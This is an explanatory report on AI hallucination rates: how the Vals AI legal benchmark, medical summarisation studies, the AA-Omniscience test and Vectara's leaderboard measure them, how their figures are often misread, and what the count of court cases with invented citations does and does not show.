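*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the testing firm Vals AI, compared four AI products with lawyers from one US firm on 200 questions about US law. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. The lawyers were experienced in legal research and could use any tool except generative AI. They averaged about 23 minutes per question, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). ChatGPT, one of the four products, had web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

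The lawyers scored 71% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%. The other three products, all built for legal work, scored between 79% and 81%. These scores are weaker evidence for Amodei's claim than they seem. Each answer could earn up to three points for accuracy, and graders took points off for omissions as well as false statements, so an entirely true answer could still score badly.

Vals AI's published examples include a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations. The AI products scored 80% to 100%, and the lawyers scored 18%. The lawyers cited the definition in the statute and one court ruling but did not explain the exceptions. Vals AI criticises them for giving a thin answer and using a weak source, but does not mention any false statements.

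An accuracy score of zero comes closer to measuring hallucination, because it means the answer was either substantively wrong or missing. The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products, which Vals AI takes to mean that the lawyers were often correct but lost marks for brevity. Some of the products' zeros may reflect missing answers, since technical faults kept Counsel Stack from answering four questions and Midpage from answering three. Even so, the zeros are some evidence against Amodei's claim.

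The products could also misread a question. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognized this as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a question about real estate, and the lowest score among them was 3%.

Invented citations lower a separate score for source quality, on which every product also beat the lawyers. That score does not isolate fabrication either, since an answer loses points for citing a lower court when a higher one has ruled. Vals AI mentions more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which lawyers used AI to prepare court submissions that contained made-up citations or incorrect legal analysis. There is no matching count for submissions prepared without AI, so this figure does not show whether lawyers make more errors with AI or without it.

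The choice of products may have favored the AI side. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, two of the three largest legal research platforms, did not take part, and that the third, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw at that stage, so companies can keep poor results from being published. Vals AI also has a commercial relationship with at least one of the participants. The human side consisted of staff from a single law firm, who may not be typical of lawyers in general.

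### Doctors and medical writers summarising documents

Human experts did clearly better than language models at summarising medical research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared language models' summaries of 100 full-length articles, mostly reports of clinical studies, with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors. They looked for conclusions that went beyond what happened in a particular sample. The signs were sweeping statements such as "parental warmth is protective", findings in the present tense, and recommendations to act.

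The odds that a summary contained such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference a little because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the model summaries did, nearly three times the experts' rate.

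The gap varied widely between models. Converting the paper's regression coefficients gives an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for the Chinese model DeepSeek. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles.

Whether this counts as hallucination is debatable. Changing "the drug reduced pain in these patients" to "the drug reduces pain" adds a claim the source did not make, so a strict summarisation test would count it. But the broader claim may well be true. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the text and did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims. Many of these departures were much less serious than inventing an author.

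The comparison with experts included no Anthropic models. In a separate comparison using 200 abstracts, broad conclusions were not significantly more common in summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in the abstracts. The Claude models might therefore have done about as well as the experts, but nobody tested them on the same articles.

GPT-4 and doctors nearly tied in another medical study. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven family doctors write 70 simulated patient records, each covering ten appointments. GPT-4 and a different doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words, following identical instructions. Three other doctors rated each summary with the full record in front of them.

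In their comments, the raters identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. The doctors' summaries got a slightly higher overall rating, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, but GPT-4's were less likely to leave out something important. A doctor took about seven minutes to read a record, and GPT-4 took about 16 seconds to produce a summary.

The raters labelled only one of the 23 inaccuracies a hallucination, and it was in a summary by GPT-4. The summary said that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. In fact, the doctor had increased it because the patient was tolerating the lower dose, and the patient had not yet had a repeat blood test.

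The raters may have chosen the label based more on who they thought wrote the summary than on the error itself. The summaries carried no names, but the raters correctly guessed whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written them about 90% of the time, and people tend to reserve the word "hallucination" for machines. A comparison like Amodei's ought to count equally false statements the same way, whoever wrote them. On that basis, GPT-4 and the doctors were level on this task, although 23 errors are too few to detect a modest difference. GPT-4 wrote its summaries between November 2023 and January 2024, so the study is also weak evidence about the models of May 2025, and weaker still about those of late 2026.

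### "More surprising ways"

A study of newspaper corrections gives some support to the other half of Amodei's remark, about the kind of errors models make. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted by type 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. The most relevant types make up about two-thirds of the total.

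| Type of error | Example | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of a person, place or organisation | "Washington State" for "Oregon State" | 57 |
| Wrong number with the right number of digits | 30 million yen for 35 million yen | 29 |
| Wrong date | June 2020 for June 2021 | 24 |
| Wrong characters with the same pronunciation | A manager's surname, Honda | 23 |
| Wrong number of digits | 2 tons for 20,000 tons | 15 |
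| Wrong unit or period | Per barrel for per gallon | 11 |

The last three types account for 49 of the 234 corrections, or 21%. Iwamoto and his colleagues looked for the same types among 620 errors by language models and found only one case. When the models got a number wrong, they usually gave another number of the same length. When they got a name wrong, they often gave another of the same kind, such as a different former prime minister instead of Shinzo Abe.

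The contrast is less clear than those totals suggest. Of the 620 model errors, 375 came from a collection in which researchers had induced models to give false answers, and a model asked for a convincing wrong number is likely to give one of the right length. If the other 245, which arose naturally, had followed the human pattern, about 51 would have been of these three types. But they were answers to general-knowledge questions, which offer fewer chances to confuse tons with thousands of tons than business news does. People also make wrong-character errors because they type Japanese by sound and then choose from a list of characters, which language models don't do.

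Also, the corrections include only mistakes that got past the newspaper's editors and that somebody later noticed, whereas the model errors came from unedited output.

The study therefore supports the claim that models err differently from humans better than the claim that their errors are more surprising. The most common human error in the table, giving one name in place of another, is also typical of models, but models seem not to make the careless slips that can make a figure absurd. A reader who knows the subject may notice "2 tons" but miss the wrong prime minister, because the name fits the sentence. Claude's legal citation likewise had the right journal and year, but a believable but wrong title and authors. "Harder to notice" might describe such errors better than "more surprising".

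One result from Peters and Chin-Yee does fit Amodei's word. Compared with a plain request for a summary, a prompt that told some of the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee did not give human writers the same instruction, but few editors would expect a writer to become less careful after being told to be accurate.

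## Hallucination rates and company claims in 2026

In November 2025, two months after OpenAI's researchers complained that most tests reward guessing, the testing firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, which penalises it. The test consists of hard factual questions, and each model receives a "hallucination rate". This rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model gets right.

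### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program that runs on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer. All are in English. The team accepts that GPT-5's wording might favour OpenAI's models.

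Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply counts as not attempted if it says that the tested model can't be certain without checking a source.

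Artificial Analysis calculates two scores from these grades. The Omniscience Index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. This is the penalty rule from Wei and colleagues with a penalty of one point. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions).

This is the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate, with partially correct answers counted among the questions the model did not get right. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, answered 36 of every 100 questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 48%, so it answered about 31 of the other 64 wrong and abstained or gave a partially correct answer on about 33. Its index was 4.8, the highest of the 36 models in the paper.

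The grading rules are lenient about hedged guesses. For a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, the grader's instructions include a sample reply in which a model says it does not know but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the reply counts as not attempted, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by putting a disclaimer before its guesses. The rules can also be harsh. A model that gives a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" is marked wrong, though few people would call that a hallucination.

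A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%, and its index of 0 would have put it fourth out of 36. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

A low rate also does not mean that a user can trust the answers a model does give. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26% in the paper, and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Leaving out partial answers, a little under 60% of each model's answers were false. Haiku had a lower rate because it gave far fewer answers.

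### What version 1.1 changed

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, then added new ones and corrected others. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index the "net score". The definition of the hallucination rate stayed the same.

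The firm warns against comparing scores between versions. The changes probably affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate. Removing questions that nearly every model gets right lowers accuracy but hardly changes the hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. The new questions could raise or lower the hallucination rate.

AA-Omniscience also counts towards the Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking of models. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, makes up another 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and has a 50% hallucination rate, an extra answer raises the combined score only if it has roughly a two-in-three chance of being right. OpenAI's researchers had asked for this kind of penalty for wrong answers in the main tests that developers compete on. But the index also includes HLE-Diamond, a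 set of 1,000 expert-level questions scored on accuracy alone, so the reform is only partial.

### Results from November 2025 to November 2026

The error rates in the table are calculated from the other scores. The approximate figures in the other columns are also calculated, and dashes mark missing figures. Most of the models ran at high or maximum reasoning effort.

| Date | Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
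|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original test** | | | | |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | about 22% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | about 31% |
| Nov 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | about 53% | 88% | about 41% |
| Apr 2026 | Grok 4.20 | – | 22% | – |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 36% | – |
| Apr 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 50% | – |
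| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| **Version 1.1** | | | | |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% | – |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |

The November 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, Artificial Analysis' launch announcement *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Most of the April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The version 1.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' results page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood at the start of November.

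The results page gives net scores for Carbon and Fable 5.1, from which the missing figures follow. Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If it got *c*% of questions right, it got 0.11 × (100 − *c*)% wrong, so

*c* − 0.11(100 − *c*) = 54,

which gives *c* ≈ 59 and an error rate of about 5%. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% wrong, out of the 32% it did not get right, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%.

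### Do newer models hallucinate less?

Newer models know more, but they aren't always less likely to guess when they don't know the answer. OpenAI's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes up an answer in such cases, rose slightly from 81% with GPT-5 to 86% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is still less likely to give a false answer to a hard question, because its accuracy was 57%, compared with 39% for GPT-5. It answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, down from 49%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6% of questions, half as many as GPT-5.

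Google's rate has fallen the most. Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both had a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The Gemini 4 models had far lower rates still on the new questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination as one of the two main reasons for that model's higher overall score. At xAI, Elon Musk's company, the rate fell from 64% with Grok 4 to 22% with Grok 4.20, and to 17% with a second version of Grok 4.20.

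Anthropic's hallucination rates started low but later rose. Its three models had the lowest rates when the test came out, and by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had improved on Opus 4.1 by 12 points. But The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, although its overall score was seven points higher. Fable 5.1's rate of about 69% is nearly twice that of Opus 4.7. The new questions could explain some of that gap, but Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% on the same questions.

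General ability is therefore a poor guide to how often a model guesses. Jackson and colleagues had found this in 2025, when Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, did better on the Omniscience Index than several models with greater general ability. Among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Musk had said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Artificial Analysis suggested that its size might explain its high accuracy, but Grok 4 still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

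Whether the more accurate model is more useful depends on how much wrong answers matter. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. It therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. Fable 5.1 might suit someone who wants ideas to check, but someone who plans to use the answers without checking them would do better with Carbon.

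### What a 4.2% rate means

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, told readers of Auton AI News that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". This suggests 42 wrong answers in every 1,000 questions. But Artificial Analysis calculates the rate only over questions that the model did not get right. If a model is right on 45% of questions, a 4.2% rate applies to the other 55%:

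0.042 × 55% ≈ 2.3%.

It would therefore give about 23 wrong answers in 1,000, a little over half as many as the article implies.

Voss also seems to have named the wrong model. The results page listed 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon less than a week before 7 November, the date Voss gives for the 4.2% figure. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Argon was not among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score was at most 46. If the 4.2% rate is Argon's, the model got between 45% and about 48% of questions right and a little over 2% wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on about half.

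The same misreading exaggerates errors more for a model that answers many questions correctly but rarely abstains. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test and an error rate of 22%, so saying that it "hallucinates 69% of the time" would overstate its error rate about threefold.

Voss appears to make the same mistake with a figure from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Voss says the report drew on AA-Omniscience data and found that "Grok 4.2" hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 at 22% under its own definition. If Grok 4.20 got half the questions right, for instance, that rate would mean it gave wrong answers to 11% of all questions. The match strongly suggests that Voss misread the figure, though it doesn't show that Stanford did.

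### Tests with documents

AA-Omniscience measures how models perform when they have to rely on memory. Many people use chatbots that can search the web or read a document, and these can have much lower error rates, as gpt-5-thinking did in OpenAI's 2025 tests. Artificial Analysis argues that memory still matters because a model needs some knowledge to choose what to search for. In its example, a model asked about "MCP" might search for "Multi Client Persistence" if it has no knowledge of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software.

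Published hallucination rates on Vectara's summarisation test appear to have risen sharply. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that Google's model ranked second on the leaderboard in October 2025, behind AntGroup's specialised model Finix S1-32B at 0.6%. By July 2026, according to Voss, the rates were 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for a model from the French company Mistral and 7% for GPT-5.4.

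The nearly fivefold rise between the two Google figures probably reflects Vectara's move to a harder set of documents, rather than Google's models getting worse at summarising. GPT-5's rate on the harder documents was above 10%, so GPT-5.4's 7% is an improvement. Voss calls these rates "the easy cases", which fits Vectara's old news stories much better than its new articles.

Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, that penalizes hallucination more heavily. Models produce finished documents for 120 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, and graders check the documents against the source material. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer than an average error rate to how a client would judge a lawyer's work, since one invented case can ruin a brief.

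Citations can be less reliable than the answers they support. Voss cites an October 2026 study by First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms made citation errors more often than they hallucinated overall. The study also found lower hallucination rates among platforms that declined to answer more often, which fits the results of Google's models on AA-Omniscience.

### What companies said in 2026

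In January 2026 Dawn Bloxwich, Google DeepMind's director of responsible development, called hallucinations an "unintended byproduct" of model creativity, according to Voss. Pichai and Altman had made the same link in earlier years.

Google's results make this a weak explanation for factual errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview guessed far less than Gemini 3 Pro and still led the Intelligence Index, which includes coding and knowledge tests. AA-Omniscience does not measure creativity, so the newer model could be less creative. But a question about the heating value of coal coke doesn't require creativity, and a model can learn to abstain on such questions and still invent freely when a user asks for a story.

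In May 2026, Voss reports, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The court treated them as Google's "own statement", so Google did not have the protection that search engines have when they merely display what others wrote.

When Altman said "maybe another year" in April 2026, he was talking about a voice model that could not run a timer, not renewing his 2023 forecast.

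### Invented citations in court

By June 2026, a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. Consultants have had the same problem. Deloitte Australia refunded part of the price of an approximately AU$440,000 government review because it contained invented academic references and a made-up quote.

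The court count is good evidence that hallucinations still cause harm, but it can't show whether models hallucinate more or less often than before. That would require a rate, such as the share of court filings prepared with AI that contain an invented citation. If the number of filings prepared with AI grew tenfold while that share fell by half, there would still be five times as many filings with invented citations. The tracker's total is also cumulative, so it would keep rising even if new cases became rare.

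The increase is still large. The tracker added about 1,400 cases in the year to June 2026, seven times as many as it had found in all previous years. Growth in AI use alone would explain this only if lawyers had prepared seven times as many filings with AI in that year as in all previous years combined. AI use may have grown that fast. Judges and opposing lawyers have also had more reason to check citations, which would raise the count even if the models hadn't changed. The count also depends on lawyers' habits, as well as on how often models make things up, because a false citation reaches a court only if the person who files it fails to check it.
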